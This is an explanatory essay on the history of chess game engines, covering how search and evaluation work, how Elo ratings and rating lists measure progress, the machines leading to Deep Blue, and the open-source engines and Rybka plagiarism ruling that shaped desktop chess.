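# Where advances in chess, shogi and Go programs came from, and why

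## What is a game engine, and how is an advance measured?

Game engines are programs that choose moves in board games such as chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Work on them began around 1950, when Claude Shannon and Alan Turing wrote papers on how a machine might play chess, and for decades researchers treated the game as a test of machine intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The best Go players remained stronger than programs until 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. A free chess program on a phone now plays better than any human.

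IBM and DeepMind are the best-known contributors to this history, but university researchers, lone hobbyists and large groups of volunteers did much of the remaining work. Working out who contributed what takes some knowledge of how an engine chooses a move and how testers measure its strength.

### Search and evaluation

Besides the code that tracks the pieces and generates legal moves, an engine has two parts. Search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The evaluation function scores a position without looking any further.

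Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values for a traditional chess evaluation function. A pawn counts 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The function then adds or subtracts points for things like an exposed king, doubled pawns or pieces with few squares to go to. An engine that could search every line to the end of the game would not need an evaluation function, but chess has far too many lines for that. A game starts with 32 pieces, and the tables of perfect play for all positions with up to seven pieces already take up 140 terabytes.

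So the engine searches a few moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches, and works backwards. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function gives the nine resulting positions these scores, in pawns, from White's side:

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +2 | +6 | +9 | +2 |
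| C | +7 | +1 | +8 | +1 |

Move B could lead to the highest score in the table, +9, but Black has no reason to allow it. Black will choose the lowest score in whichever row White picks, so White should pick the row whose lowest score is highest, which is A, with +3. Programmers call this rule minimax. In a deeper tree, the engine works back level by level, taking the maximum where White moves and the minimum where Black moves, until it has a score for the current position.

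Alpha-beta search finds the same move with less work. Once the engine has finished row A, White is sure of +3. The engine turns to B, and the first reply scores +2. Black can therefore hold B to +2 or less, so B cannot beat A whatever the other two replies score, and the engine skips them. In row C the first reply, +7, settles nothing. The second, +1, rules the move out, and the engine skips the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine. (Alpha is the score that the searching side has already secured, here +3. Beta is the matching limit for the opponent.)

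The saving depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves. It evaluates all nine positions if it takes the rows in the order C, B, A, but only five if it starts with A and looks at Black's best reply first in every row. Regan notes that perfect ordering reduces the work to roughly the square root of the full tree. At 35 legal moves per position and eight moves of lookahead, counting each side's moves separately, that means a few million positions instead of more than two trillion. Engines usually search to depth one, then two, then three, because each round supplies a good guess at the best moves for the next.

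With alpha-beta search alone, each extra ply (a move by one side) still multiplies the work by about six. Later programs got that factor below two by searching unpromising moves less deeply, at the risk of missing a strong move. Engines also play out captures and checks before they evaluate a position. Otherwise, an engine that stopped after "queen takes pawn" would count a pawn won and miss the recapture, a problem Shannon had already noticed.

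The three games challenge this design in different ways. Chess has 30 to 40 legal moves in a typical position, few enough for alpha-beta search to reach a useful depth. Shogi has about twice as many because players can drop captured pieces back onto the board as their own, which also keeps the board from emptying as the game goes on. Go has 361 possible first moves, but scoring a position is a bigger problem because all stones are alike and whether a group survives can depend on fighting dozens of moves ahead.

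### Elo ratings

Engines, like human players, get their ratings from results. The Elo system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, turns the rating difference *d* between two players into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

- For a difference of 10 points, 10^(−0.025) is 0.944, and 1/1.944 gives 0.514. The stronger player should score 51.4 points in 100 games.
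- For 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and the expected score is 64 in 100.
- For 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and the expected score is 90.9 in 100.

A score of 64 out of 100 games could be 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws, and the rating formula does not distinguish them. The formula also uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. An engine's 3,700 and a grandmaster's 2,700 are therefore comparable only if engines and humans have played each other enough, and they hardly have. Regan estimates that all the notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions, over 40 years, number in the low hundreds.

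Small gains take many games to detect. A gain of ten Elo points brings 1.4 extra points per 100 games, and distinguishing that gain from luck by two standard errors takes nearly 5,000 games if none are drawn and about half as many if half are drawn. That is a lot of computer time for someone working alone, which is why Stockfish, an open-source chess engine developed by volunteers, runs its tests on donated computers through a system called Fishtest.

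Very large gaps in strength are also hard to measure. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 post, describes a match on a modern computer between Stockfish and Rebel 6, from a family of programs that was among the best of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. No finite rating difference corresponds to a score of 100 percent, so the match showed only that the gap was huge. Measuring it properly requires a series of opponents of intermediate strength.

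### The independent rating lists

Rating lists rank programs by their game results. According to the blog post *SSDF* (2012), the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published its first list in 1984 in its magazine, *PLY*. Members played the games at home on their own machines, and SSDF counted only games played at a tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) is based on 162,991 games by 435 computers. In the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, begun by De Billoëz (2026), the engine tester John Kominek called the list defunct.

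SSDF lowered its whole list several times, by 100 points in 2000 alone, to keep its ratings in line with human ones. A bigger problem with using the list to measure progress is that each rating applies to a program on a particular machine. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one odd jump in 2008, worth about four years of normal progress, in an otherwise steady record. That year, SSDF moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a strong new program, Rybka 3, arrived. Other lists, which had kept their hardware, also showed a jump, but a smaller one.

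A second group of enthusiasts has run the Computer Chess Rating Lists, or CCRL, since 2005, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Its testers own different computers, so each runs a speed benchmark and adjusts the time limit to match a fixed standard, which for the main list is 40 moves in 15 minutes on one particular Intel processor. All engines in a match use the same general opening book, limited to 12 moves a side, and testers switch off the engines' own books and any learning between games. A standard match lasts 30 games, and testers try not to pair engines more than 400 rating points apart.

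By May 2026 the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a spare-time effort, covered 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs. Stockfish 17.1 led it at 3792, give or take 10 points, but Torch v4 was too close to call a winner, at 3785, give or take 14. On CCRL's slower list the same version of Stockfish was rated about 200 points lower. Kominek attributes this to the lists being separate pools of players, and to engines making fewer mistakes when they have more time, which narrows the differences between them. Comparing ratings is therefore risky unless they come from the same list.

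### Why self-tests overstate gains

Developers mostly test a new version against the previous one, which quickly shows whether the change helped. This method overstates progress against other engines. Between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, released about eight years apart, the project's own tests add up to a gain of 631 Elo points. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* points out that the gap is only 379 on CCRL, where both versions played many unrelated engines. Under the Elo formula, a 631-point lead predicts a score of 97 percent against the older version, and a 379-point lead predicts 90 percent.

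The most likely reason is that two successive versions share most of their code, and so most of their strengths and weaknesses. The few things that changed decide their games. An improvement that reliably beats the previous version may matter less against an unrelated engine, which has different weaknesses.

An experiment by Kominek shows how far ratings can drift when engines play only against themselves. He let several Stockfish versions play each other at up to about 262,000 positions searched per move. Above that, each version played only against itself, with one side searching more positions than the other. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose above 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use a neural network for evaluation and are much stronger, levelled off around 3600. Version 10 was also rated above version 11, but version 11 scored 55.6 percent against it over 648 games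 at about 537 million positions per move. Kominek concluded that such experiments should include as many pairings between different versions as possible.

Self-testing does not explain all of the 252-point discrepancy, because the choice of openings also has a large effect. In Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 17 leads version 14 by 164 points when games start from deliberately unbalanced openings and by 72 when they start from ordinary ones, with the same clock. Balanced openings produce more draws, which bring the scores closer together. CCRL uses ordinary openings, and its rating formula may compress differences further. In the forum thread *CCRL question re bayeselo* (2023), the chess programmer Larry Kaufman argued that the formula's setting for draws was ten years out of date and that a current one would probably spread the ratings out. So 379 may be somewhat low, but it is still the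 better measure of how an engine stood against its rivals, because it comes from games against them.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson played his chess machine Belle against itself at different search depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 Elo points, but a follow-up showed the gains shrinking beyond depth seven. In 1990, after extensive self-play experiments of their own, Hans Berliner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University warned that projections of playing strength from such results kept coming out too high. The builders of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, were more hopeful and projected a rating of 3400 for a search of 14 or 15 ply. In a later chart that Regan cites, Deep Blue is listed at 13 ply with a rating of 2700 to 2750.

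Modern release notes need to be read with the same care. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points on version 16, Stockfish 18 up to 46 on version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, up to 44 on version 18. These gains add up to at most 136 points, all measured between versions of Stockfish.

Testers can measure an advance more robustly by giving the older engine more thinking time until the match is even. The extra time needed barely depends on which openings they use. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in very fast games, and about 16 times as long when Stockfish 17 has a minute per game plus a little extra for each move.

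### Who counts as a producer

CCRL sorts engines by licence, as commercial, free, open source or private. That says little about who made them, since a company can publish its code and a hobbyist can keep his secret. For tracing where advances came from, four kinds of producer are more useful:

- A **university** is the producer when staff or students do the work as part of their research or study.
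- A **company** is the producer when it pays people to build the engine, whether to sell it or to show what its technology can do.
- A **hobbyist** develops an engine outside paid work. The day job does not matter, and a professional programmer who writes a chess engine in the evenings is a hobbyist here.
- A **volunteer project** has many unpaid contributors, who give code, computer time or both.

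People move between these groups. Several of the people who built Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon went on to build Deep Blue at IBM, so the ideas came partly from a university and the later funding came from a company. Volunteer projects also borrow from each other. The Stockfish team rescored positions with a network from Leela, a different open-source engine, and trained version 19 on them. It makes more sense to credit each step to whoever took it, and to name the source of the money or hardware separately, than to give a whole engine one label.

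### Dating an origin

Disputes over who invented something in this field often arise because people date the invention by different events. The date could be when someone first stated the idea, when someone (often a different person) first built a strong program that used it, or when code that anyone could read and copy first appeared.

Decades can separate these events. Bitboards, which store the squares occupied by each kind of piece as the bits of a single 64-bit number, were discussed in the late 1950s. Regan credits 64-bit processors with making them the decisive choice, and those reached ordinary computers much later. Cray Blitz, Robert Hyatt's program for Cray supercomputers, was among the strongest in the world in the early 1980s. Its descendant Crafty, whose code was openly published for other programmers to study, came in the following decade.

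The same question of credit arises for NNUE, the small neural network that Stockfish now uses to evaluate positions, designed so that each move requires recomputing only a small part of it. Stockfish 12 brought NNUE to a wide chess public in 2020, and against version 11 it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. Stockfish is a volunteer project, and its team wrote in the release announcement that the idea had first appeared in shogi.

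## Who built the chess machines that led to Deep Blue?

Shannon's 1950 paper was the first published account of how to program a computer to play chess. No computer could yet run Turing's program, published in 1953, so he worked out its moves by hand.

Shannon described two ways to keep the calculation manageable. A Type A program examines every legal move down to a fixed depth. A Type B program picks out a few promising moves and follows those further, as strong human players do. The historian Nathan Ensmenger points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A to play slowly and badly, but described only Type A in detail.

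Alex Bernstein, a programmer at IBM and a chess player, chose Type B for the first working program, which he completed with colleagues in 1957. It used a list of priorities to choose seven moves to consider in each position. Searching four plies this way leads to 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions, compared with about 1.5 million for a program that tries 35 moves in each position. But if the right move came eighth, the program never considered it.

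### Several inventors of alpha-beta

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, said he thought of alpha-beta search in 1956, when he heard Bernstein present plans for a chess program at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy told him that the program needed it, but Bernstein was not convinced. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw used a pruning method in their 1958 chess program, although McCarthy was never sure whether it was the same one.

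McCarthy's own version was more complicated than it had to be. It used an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each position, and he did not realise that a simpler rule would always give the same answer as full minimax. He credited that discovery to two colleagues at MIT, whose memo on the subject dates from 1961. In the revised version, Edwards and Hart (1963), in *The α-β Heuristic*, also gave a theorem by their colleague Levin on how much work the method saves. With *b* moves in every position and a depth of *n* plies, minimax scores *b*ⁿ final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta search needs only:

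- 2*b*^(n/2) − 1 positions when *n* is even;
- *b*^((n+1)/2) + *b*^((n−1)/2) − 1 positions when *n* is odd.

With three moves and three replies to each, the best case is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, as in the earlier example. At four plies, it is 17 out of 81.

Alexander Brudno worked out the mathematics separately in Moscow, and McCarthy also considered the Soviet work independent. Brudno's 1963 article is the first paper on alpha-beta search, according to Schaeffer in *CHESS*, an illustrated history of the computer championships by a former competitor. The method can be dated to a conversation in 1956, a program in 1958, a laboratory memo in 1961 or a journal article in 1963, depending on which of these one counts.

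### Borrowed mainframes

Early chess programmers worked at institutions that had already paid for a computer. Alan Kotok and four fellow students at MIT began a program in 1959, building on McCarthy's research, and by 1962 it could beat amateurs, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. In Moscow, Alexander Kronrod ran a laboratory that did calculations for atomic reactors. According to Ensmenger, when Kronrod had to justify spending expensive machine time on correspondence chess in 1965, he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, meaning that it could serve the field as the fruit fly had served genetics. His institute's program won a match against Kotok's, and according to *Computer Chess and Search*, the scientists involved went on to write Kaissa, the first world computer chess champion.

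Richard Greenblatt, another MIT programmer and a good chess player, thought he could improve on Kotok's program. According to *MacHack Attack*, he got four hours a day on a PDP-6 computer, which its manufacturer had donated to MIT, and wrote code on paper the rest of the time. His program, Mac Hack, examined about ten positions a second. In 1967 it became the first program to beat a human in a tournament game.

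Mac Hack was also the first program with a transposition table, which stores the scores of positions already searched. The same position often arises from the same moves in a different order, and the table saves the program from searching it again. The program needs a quick way to recognise a position, and Regan describes the usual one. Each combination of piece and square has its own fixed random 64-bit number, 768 in all. The program combines the numbers for every piece on the board using exclusive-or, along with a few more for castling rights and similar details, to give the position a key. After a move, it updates the key by removing the number for the old square and adding the one for the new square. It uses the key to find the position in the table, then checks that the stored search went deep enough to be useful.

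The program that later engines copied came from Northwestern University. David Slate, a physics graduate student, took up chess programming in 1968 and soon joined Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen. Versions of their program, called Chess, won the US computer championship in 1970, 1971, 1972, 1973 and 1975 (Slate and Atkin 1988, *Chess 4.5*, first printed in 1977). In 1973, after a suggestion from Peter Frey, Slate and Atkin replaced selective search with a full-width search of every move, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*).

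Ensmenger says that programmers almost completely abandoned Type B, or selective, search after Chess 4.0's tournament wins. But the Northwestern program had won its first three titles with selective search, so winning tournaments did not by itself show that full-width search was better. Search depth did more to settle the question. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) reports that once Chess 4.x and Tech, another early full-width program, could search five plies ahead, selective programs frequently lost to them through tactical oversights. A few selective programs continued to compete, and Tony Marsland's Awit tied for second place at the 1983 world championship.

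Chess 4.x also used iterative deepening, or searching in ever deeper rounds. It may not have been the first program to do so, but the Deep Blue team later cited Slate and Atkin's chapter for iterative deepening, transposition tables and quiescence search, which plays out captures. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search multiplies the positions searched by two to four, while four more plies can multiply them by a thousand. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, considered all modern chess machines to be clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another.

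### Supercomputers and custom hardware

The list of world computer champions, from Schaeffer's tables, shows how varied the hardware became:

| Year | Winner | Built by | Hardware | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Kaissa | Moscow researchers | ICL mainframe | not listed |
| 1977 | Chess 4.6 | Northwestern group | Control Data Cyber 176 | not listed |
| 1980 | Belle | Bell Labs | PDP-11 and custom boards | not listed |
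| 1983 | Cray Blitz | Robert Hyatt and two others | Cray X-MP | 25,000–75,000 |
| 1986 | Four-way tie, including Cray Blitz and HiTech | various | from workstations to a Cray | 45,000–175,000 where listed |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Carnegie Mellon group | custom chips | 1,000,000 |
| 1992 | ChessMachine | Ed Schröder | PC with an ARM2 processor | 6,500 |
| 1995 | Fritz | Frans Morsch and two others | Pentium PC | not listed |

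Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, and Joe Condon built the chess machine Belle. Thompson began with ordinary software, then built hardware because faster machines played better. In 1983 Belle became the first machine to earn a master's title from the US Chess Federation, according to Schaeffer in *(Game-)tree searcher search*.

A normal processor generates moves by working through the pieces one after another. Belle generated them in special circuits, and its design was the starting point for the move generators in Deep Thought and Deep Blue. These generators had an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square, which worked out all the possible moves at the same time. A second circuit then selected moves to try, starting with captures of high-valued pieces by low-valued ones, then other captures, then quiet moves in order of how central they were. This rough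 ordering takes little computation and lets alpha-beta search skip many positions.

At the 1983 championship, Belle searched 110,000 positions a second on a small PDP-11 with its chess hardware attached. Cray Blitz searched fewer on a supercomputer but won the event. Hyatt had entered an earlier version of Cray Blitz in 1977 on a much less powerful computer and scored 1½ points out of 4. He needed a Cray to switch to full-width search while keeping most of the program's chess knowledge, which took a lot of computation to use.

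HiTech, built at Carnegie Mellon University by Hans Berliner, Carl Ebeling and others, also generated its moves in custom chips. Outside the universities and large companies, Tony and Linda Scherzer built Bebe from standard bit-slice parts, which designers can combine into a custom processor. At the World Computer Chess Championship, Bebe tied for second in 1983, tied for first in 1986 and came second in 1989.

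### Microcomputer programmers

Home computers let people without institutional backing write chess programs. Peter Jennings's Microchess of 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. The Computer History Museum's *Chess For Everyone* describes early hobbyists who shared what they knew through computer clubs and magazines. Commercial firms then invested in programming, which produced better programs. Dan and Kathe Spracklen won the first three world microcomputer championships, between 1980 and 1983. Richard Lang won the next nine, from 1984 to 1993, most of them with programs for the Mephisto chess computers.

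Programs on small computers did surprisingly well against big machines. At the 1986 world championship, Ed Schröder's Rebel ran on a 6502, a processor found in home computers, and searched about 500 positions a second, while HiTech searched 175,000. Schröder narrowly missed the title when his machine overheated in the last round. In 1989 Lang's Mephisto, searching 2,000 positions a second, scored 3½ out of 5, the same as Cray Blitz and HiTech, which each searched 100,000. Schröder won the title in 1992 with 4½ out of 5, ahead of Zugzwang, a University of Paderborn program running on 1,024 processors.

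Five games are too few to rank programs reliably, and Schaeffer says that Schröder reached lost positions in three of his 1992 games. Deep Thought, Cray Blitz and Bebe were absent that year. Still, over three championships the best microcomputer programs won or finished within a point and a half of the winner, often against machines at least 50 times as fast, so they must have made good use of the few positions they searched.

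One reason was null-move pruning. When White looks so well placed in a line that Black would never allow it, the engine lets White pass, which is illegal in chess, and searches Black's replies to a reduced depth. If White still stands well enough after giving away a turn, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the engine drops the line. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, so a search two plies shallower takes roughly a thirty-sixth as much work. The method fails in positions where passing would be better than any legal move, which occur mostly in endgames.

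*Verified Null-Move Pruning* credits null-move pruning to Don Beal (1989), Gordon Goetsch and Murray Campbell (1990) and Chrilly Donninger (1993). Programmers disagreed about its origin in a discussion preserved in the *Computer Chess Club Archives*. Hyatt described a gradual development over 15 years that began with Kaissa. Another participant replied that he had seen no sign of it in the literature on Kaissa, and that Beal's article was mostly about applying the idea in quiescence search.

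Academics published the first research, but microcomputer programmers brought it into common use. Ernst Heinz, a computer scientist at Karlsruhe, wrote that brute-force programs lost their dominance around 1990, when the null move became popular on microcomputers.

### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon when he fitted a move generator based on Belle's onto a single chip. One of his aims was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle about a thousand times faster. Campbell, who had worked on HiTech, and Thomas Anantharaman, Mike Browne and Andreas Nowatzyk joined the effort. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, give the line of machines that followed:

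| Machine | First played | Chess chips | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| ChipTest-m | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, and the next year it won the world computer championship with a perfect score. Its developers were working at a university at the time. In 1989 and 1990 Hsu, Campbell and Anantharaman moved to IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. Joe Hoane replaced Anantharaman at the end of 1990.

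IBM funded the builders' full-time work for years, along with new chip designs, and supplied one of its own parallel computers, the RS/6000 SP. Even with this support, the Deep Blue prototype, which had 14 chess chips, lost to a smaller rival, Fritz, at the 1995 world computer chess championship and finished half a point behind it, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*.

The first full Deep Blue met Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. The score was 2–2 after four games, but Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2. Hsu thought Kasparov had found gaps in the machine's chess knowledge, as the international master David Levy had done in beating Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984. The team therefore built a new chip with as much adjustable knowledge as possible and put speed second. The new chip could recognise over 8,000 patterns, up from about 6,400, and grandmaster Joel Benjamin's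 test games helped expose weaknesses.

One of the patterns concerned rooks. A rook is strong on a file with no pawns in the way, so it gets a bonus there. The new chip gave about half that bonus to a rook behind a pawn that could soon clear the file by capturing. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critical in the second game of the rematch.

In May 1997 Deep Blue won by 3½–2½. It had 480 chess chips on 30 processors. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the theoretical maximum was about a billion. Deep Blue reached the usually quoted speed of 200 million in quiet positions. During the match it averaged 126 million in searches longer than a minute, because the processors could not divide the work efficiently.

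In a typical 12-ply search, Hsu writes, one processor searched the first four plies, all 30 searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four and did the quiescence search. Software on the processors handled fewer than one percent of the positions but covered two-thirds of the depth, so the designers could make its search as selective as they liked without slowing the machine down.

They used that freedom to follow forcing lines. When one side had only one good move, the program added credit to the line in quarter-ply steps and extended it once the credit reached a threshold. In three minutes, Deep Blue searched all moves to about 12 plies and some forcing lines to about 40. The team estimated that the selective search reduced full-width depth by about two plies, and thought this worthwhile.

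Deep Blue used null moves to detect threats but not to prune its search. The team had not found the early research on null-move pruning, some of it Campbell's own, convincing enough to build the technique into hardware. In their 2001 paper, Campbell and colleagues conceded that pruning might have improved the search significantly. Cheap PC programs had been using null-move pruning for years.

### Brute force and understanding

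Ensmenger criticizes the contest for turning a research question into a race. Minimax programs were easy to write and modify, and they improved with every faster computer. Tournaments and ratings made the progress visible every year, which helped after the Lighthill report, a critical British report of the 1970s, had damaged funding for artificial intelligence. From 1980, the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat the world champion. Newell and Simon had wanted a chess program to make good moves for the right reasons, but researchers gave up that goal to win games. McCarthy compared the outcome to what would have happened if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding fruit flies for racing: "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

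Some of this overstates the case. "Brute force" describes Deep Blue poorly, because its builders spent most of the time between the two matches on its chess knowledge and gave up search depth to follow forcing lines. The machine was also less secret than Ensmenger suggests when he writes that IBM never revealed its workings to researchers' satisfaction. The 2001 paper prints the core of the search algorithm and describes each table of the evaluation function. But it omits most of the values in those tables, and IBM took the machine apart after the match, so nobody else could test it. The claim that chess drew researchers away from more productive work is hard to check because it depends on what they would have done instead, and only a handful of people at IBM worked on the machine.

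His argument about understanding is stronger. Deep Blue's knowledge came from grandmasters and from programmers who adjusted it mostly by hand, and it was useful only for chess. Research that Ensmenger cites found that human players seldom look more than one or two moves ahead and rely on recognising patterns. Kasparov finished only one point behind a machine that searched 126 million positions a second, and nothing in its design explains how he did it.

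## How did open-source programs come to lead desktop chess?

In the mid-1990s the strongest chess programs for home computers were commercial products such as Richard Lang's Genius and Ed Schröder's Rebel. Their developers kept the source code (the program as programmers write and read it) to themselves, so rivals could see which moves a program played but not how it chose them.

Robert Hyatt, who had written Cray Blitz, wrote its successor, Crafty, in the common programming language C, built it around bitboards and published the code on the internet. In the documentation he advised people who wanted the strongest opponent to buy Genius, Rebel or another commercial program, and invited everyone else to send him code and suggestions. Crafty later influenced programs for other games too, including the shogi program Bonanza.

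Anyone could read Crafty's source code, but the program was not fully open source, because its licence forbade entering it in competitions without Hyatt's permission. In an email reproduced in the *Package* file for Crafty in Debian, a free operating system, he said he only wanted to stop people from copying the code, calling it their own and entering it in tournaments. That had already happened at least three times.

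### Fruit and late move reductions

Fabien Letouzey released his engine Fruit in 2004 and published improved versions until version 2.1 in June 2005. He used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and pass on a program but requires whoever distributes a changed version to supply its source code on the same terms. At the 2005 world computer championship in Reykjavik, Fruit finished second with 8½ points out of 11, ahead of the former champions Junior and Shredder.

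Letouzey later said that he could not think of a search feature in Fruit that nobody had described before. Riis (2012) argued in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)* that Letouzey's achievement was to express old ideas far more cleanly and efficiently than anyone else had.

One of those ideas was late move reductions, which depend on the engine trying the most promising moves first. If that ordering is good, a move that refutes the line leading to the position nearly always turns up among the first few or not at all. *About history pruning* (Romstad, 2005) explained how an engine can use this by searching the first few moves to full depth and, if none refutes the line, searching the rest less deeply. If a late move does unexpectedly well in the shallower search, the engine normally searches it again to full depth.

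Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, none of which refutes the line, and each extra ply multiplies the work by six. An engine that searches three moves fully and the other 27 one ply shallower does the work of 3 + 27/6 = 7.5 full searches instead of 30. Engines got the factor per ply below two by repeating this saving at every level of the tree. The shallower searches are most likely to miss quiet moves whose point appears only several plies later.

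Fruit searched the first three moves in each position normally. It searched a later move less deeply only if that move had a poor record elsewhere in the search, judged against a threshold of 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. In *Fruit and History Reductions*, Ed Schröder copied these settings from the source code and asked other programmers to explain them. Toga, an engine derived from Fruit, skipped late moves altogether. In *late move pruning vs. reductions*, the forum member jdart observed that Toga reached high depths quickly but took more risks.

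Programmers had used forms of late move reductions for years. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, the technique became popular in 2005, after two open-source engines, Fruit and Tord Romstad's Glaurung, had used it.

Established engines improved sharply at about the same time. According to Riis, six months after the release of Fruit 2.1 the commercial engine HIARCS made its biggest gain in twelve years, and Junior improved even more. Riis was arguing that everyone had learned from Fruit, so he had a reason to stress the pattern. He also noted that computers had just become fast enough for programmers to test their engines in new ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Fruit. But Schröder's question shows that at least one commercial author was studying Fruit's code.

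### Rybka and the engines taken from it

Vasik Rajlich released Rybka 1.0 beta in December 2005 and won a tournament in Paderborn with it the same month. An earlier version had a rating of about 2064 in one competition, and the beta had a rating of 2919 little more than a year later. The two ratings may come from different pools of players, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 855-point difference.

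Rajlich said in an interview that he had gone through Fruit's source code "forwards and backwards and took many things". He guessed that Rybka would have been only 20 points weaker if Fruit had never appeared. He kept Rybka's code secret, and Rybka led the rating lists for about five years, by as much as 150 points on equal hardware.

Rybka's lead came partly from how its developers tuned it. Larry Kaufman, a chess master who joined Rajlich around the start of 2007, adjusted the evaluation function by field testing. The tuner changes a number, such as the bonus for a rook on an open file, plays many games between the old and new versions, and keeps the change if the new version scores better. Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) credits this method with helping produce the big jump from Rybka 2.3.1 to Rybka 3 in 2008.

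Other programmers then reverse-engineered Rybka by translating the machine code that buyers received into something readable. In May 2007 somebody calling himself Jury Osipov released Strelka, an engine that gave the same analysis as Rybka in many positions. He published the source code of version 2.0 in January 2008, and Rajlich said it was obviously a clone of Rybka 1.0 beta. In 2009 three people using false names published Ippolit. Rajlich called it a disassembled Rybka 3 "with changes", and said the changes were considerable but nowhere near enough to put its origin in doubt. Riis also reports that somebody posing as Kaufman emailed Rajlich and got him to reveal how he tuned his evaluation function.

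Robert Houdart then used ideas from Ippolit in his closed engine Houdini. He acknowledged on his website that Houdini would not be nearly as strong without Ippolit and Stockfish. The Week in Chess noted in *Rybka banned by International Games Federation* that Houdini had overtaken Rybka by mid-2011. In five years the ideas had passed from an open program to a closed one, then through anonymous published code to another closed one.

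### The ruling against Rybka

Osipov said that he had based Strelka on Fruit, while Rajlich said that it was a copy of Rybka. Letouzey had examined Strelka's code and found that it was a complete rewrite of Fruit's algorithms using bitboards, with some original ideas added. In an open letter in January 2011, he pointed out that if Rajlich was also right, much of Rybka 1.0 beta must have come from Fruit. In March, fourteen programmers, including Letouzey, Romstad and Schröder, complained to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the world computer championship.

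The ICGA set up a panel of chess programmers and other experts. They did not have Rybka's source code, so they worked from the machine code. Their main findings, as van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, describe them, concerned different versions:

- Nearly all of Rybka 1.0 beta's evaluation function came from Fruit. The matches included the formulas for scoring each piece on each square, the counting of available moves and the assessment of king safety.
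- An earlier version contained hundreds of lines that appeared to come from Crafty, including obsolete code that Hyatt had left in by accident.

Tournament Rule 2 required entrants whose code derived from other people's to name those people in their submission. Sixteen of the 34 panel members voted, all for guilty, and the ICGA's executive agreed 5–0. In June 2011 the ICGA's president announced in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011) that the association had annulled Rybka's four world titles from 2007 to 2010, banned Rajlich for life and demanded his prize money back. Rajlich had offered almost no defence beyond an email saying that Rybka contained no game-playing code written by others and that the vague phrase about derived code did not apply to it.

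Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London and a moderator of the Rybka forum, defended Rajlich in a series of articles. Rajlich had acknowledged Fruit in the interview and in Rybka's documentation, so Riis did not consider this plagiarism. He argued that the evaluation features the two programs shared were common ideas, not code. In part three he listed ten substantive differences between the evaluations, and in part four he argued that the ICGA had made up its "Rybka code" to look like Fruit.

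He also cited a test of playing style in which Kai Laskos measured how often engines chose the same move in a large set of positions, then grouped them by similarity. Strelka 2.0 was very close to Rybka 1.0 beta. Several engines were grouped with Fruit, but Rybka was not.

Levy replied that the question was whether Rajlich had broken the rule, not whether it was a good rule. In ICGA (2012) he traced the whole affair to Rajlich's failure to name Letouzey on his entry forms. Thanking Fruit in the documentation does not answer that charge. Nor does the test of playing style, because an engine can borrow the terms of another engine's evaluation function and still choose different moves if its weights and search are different.

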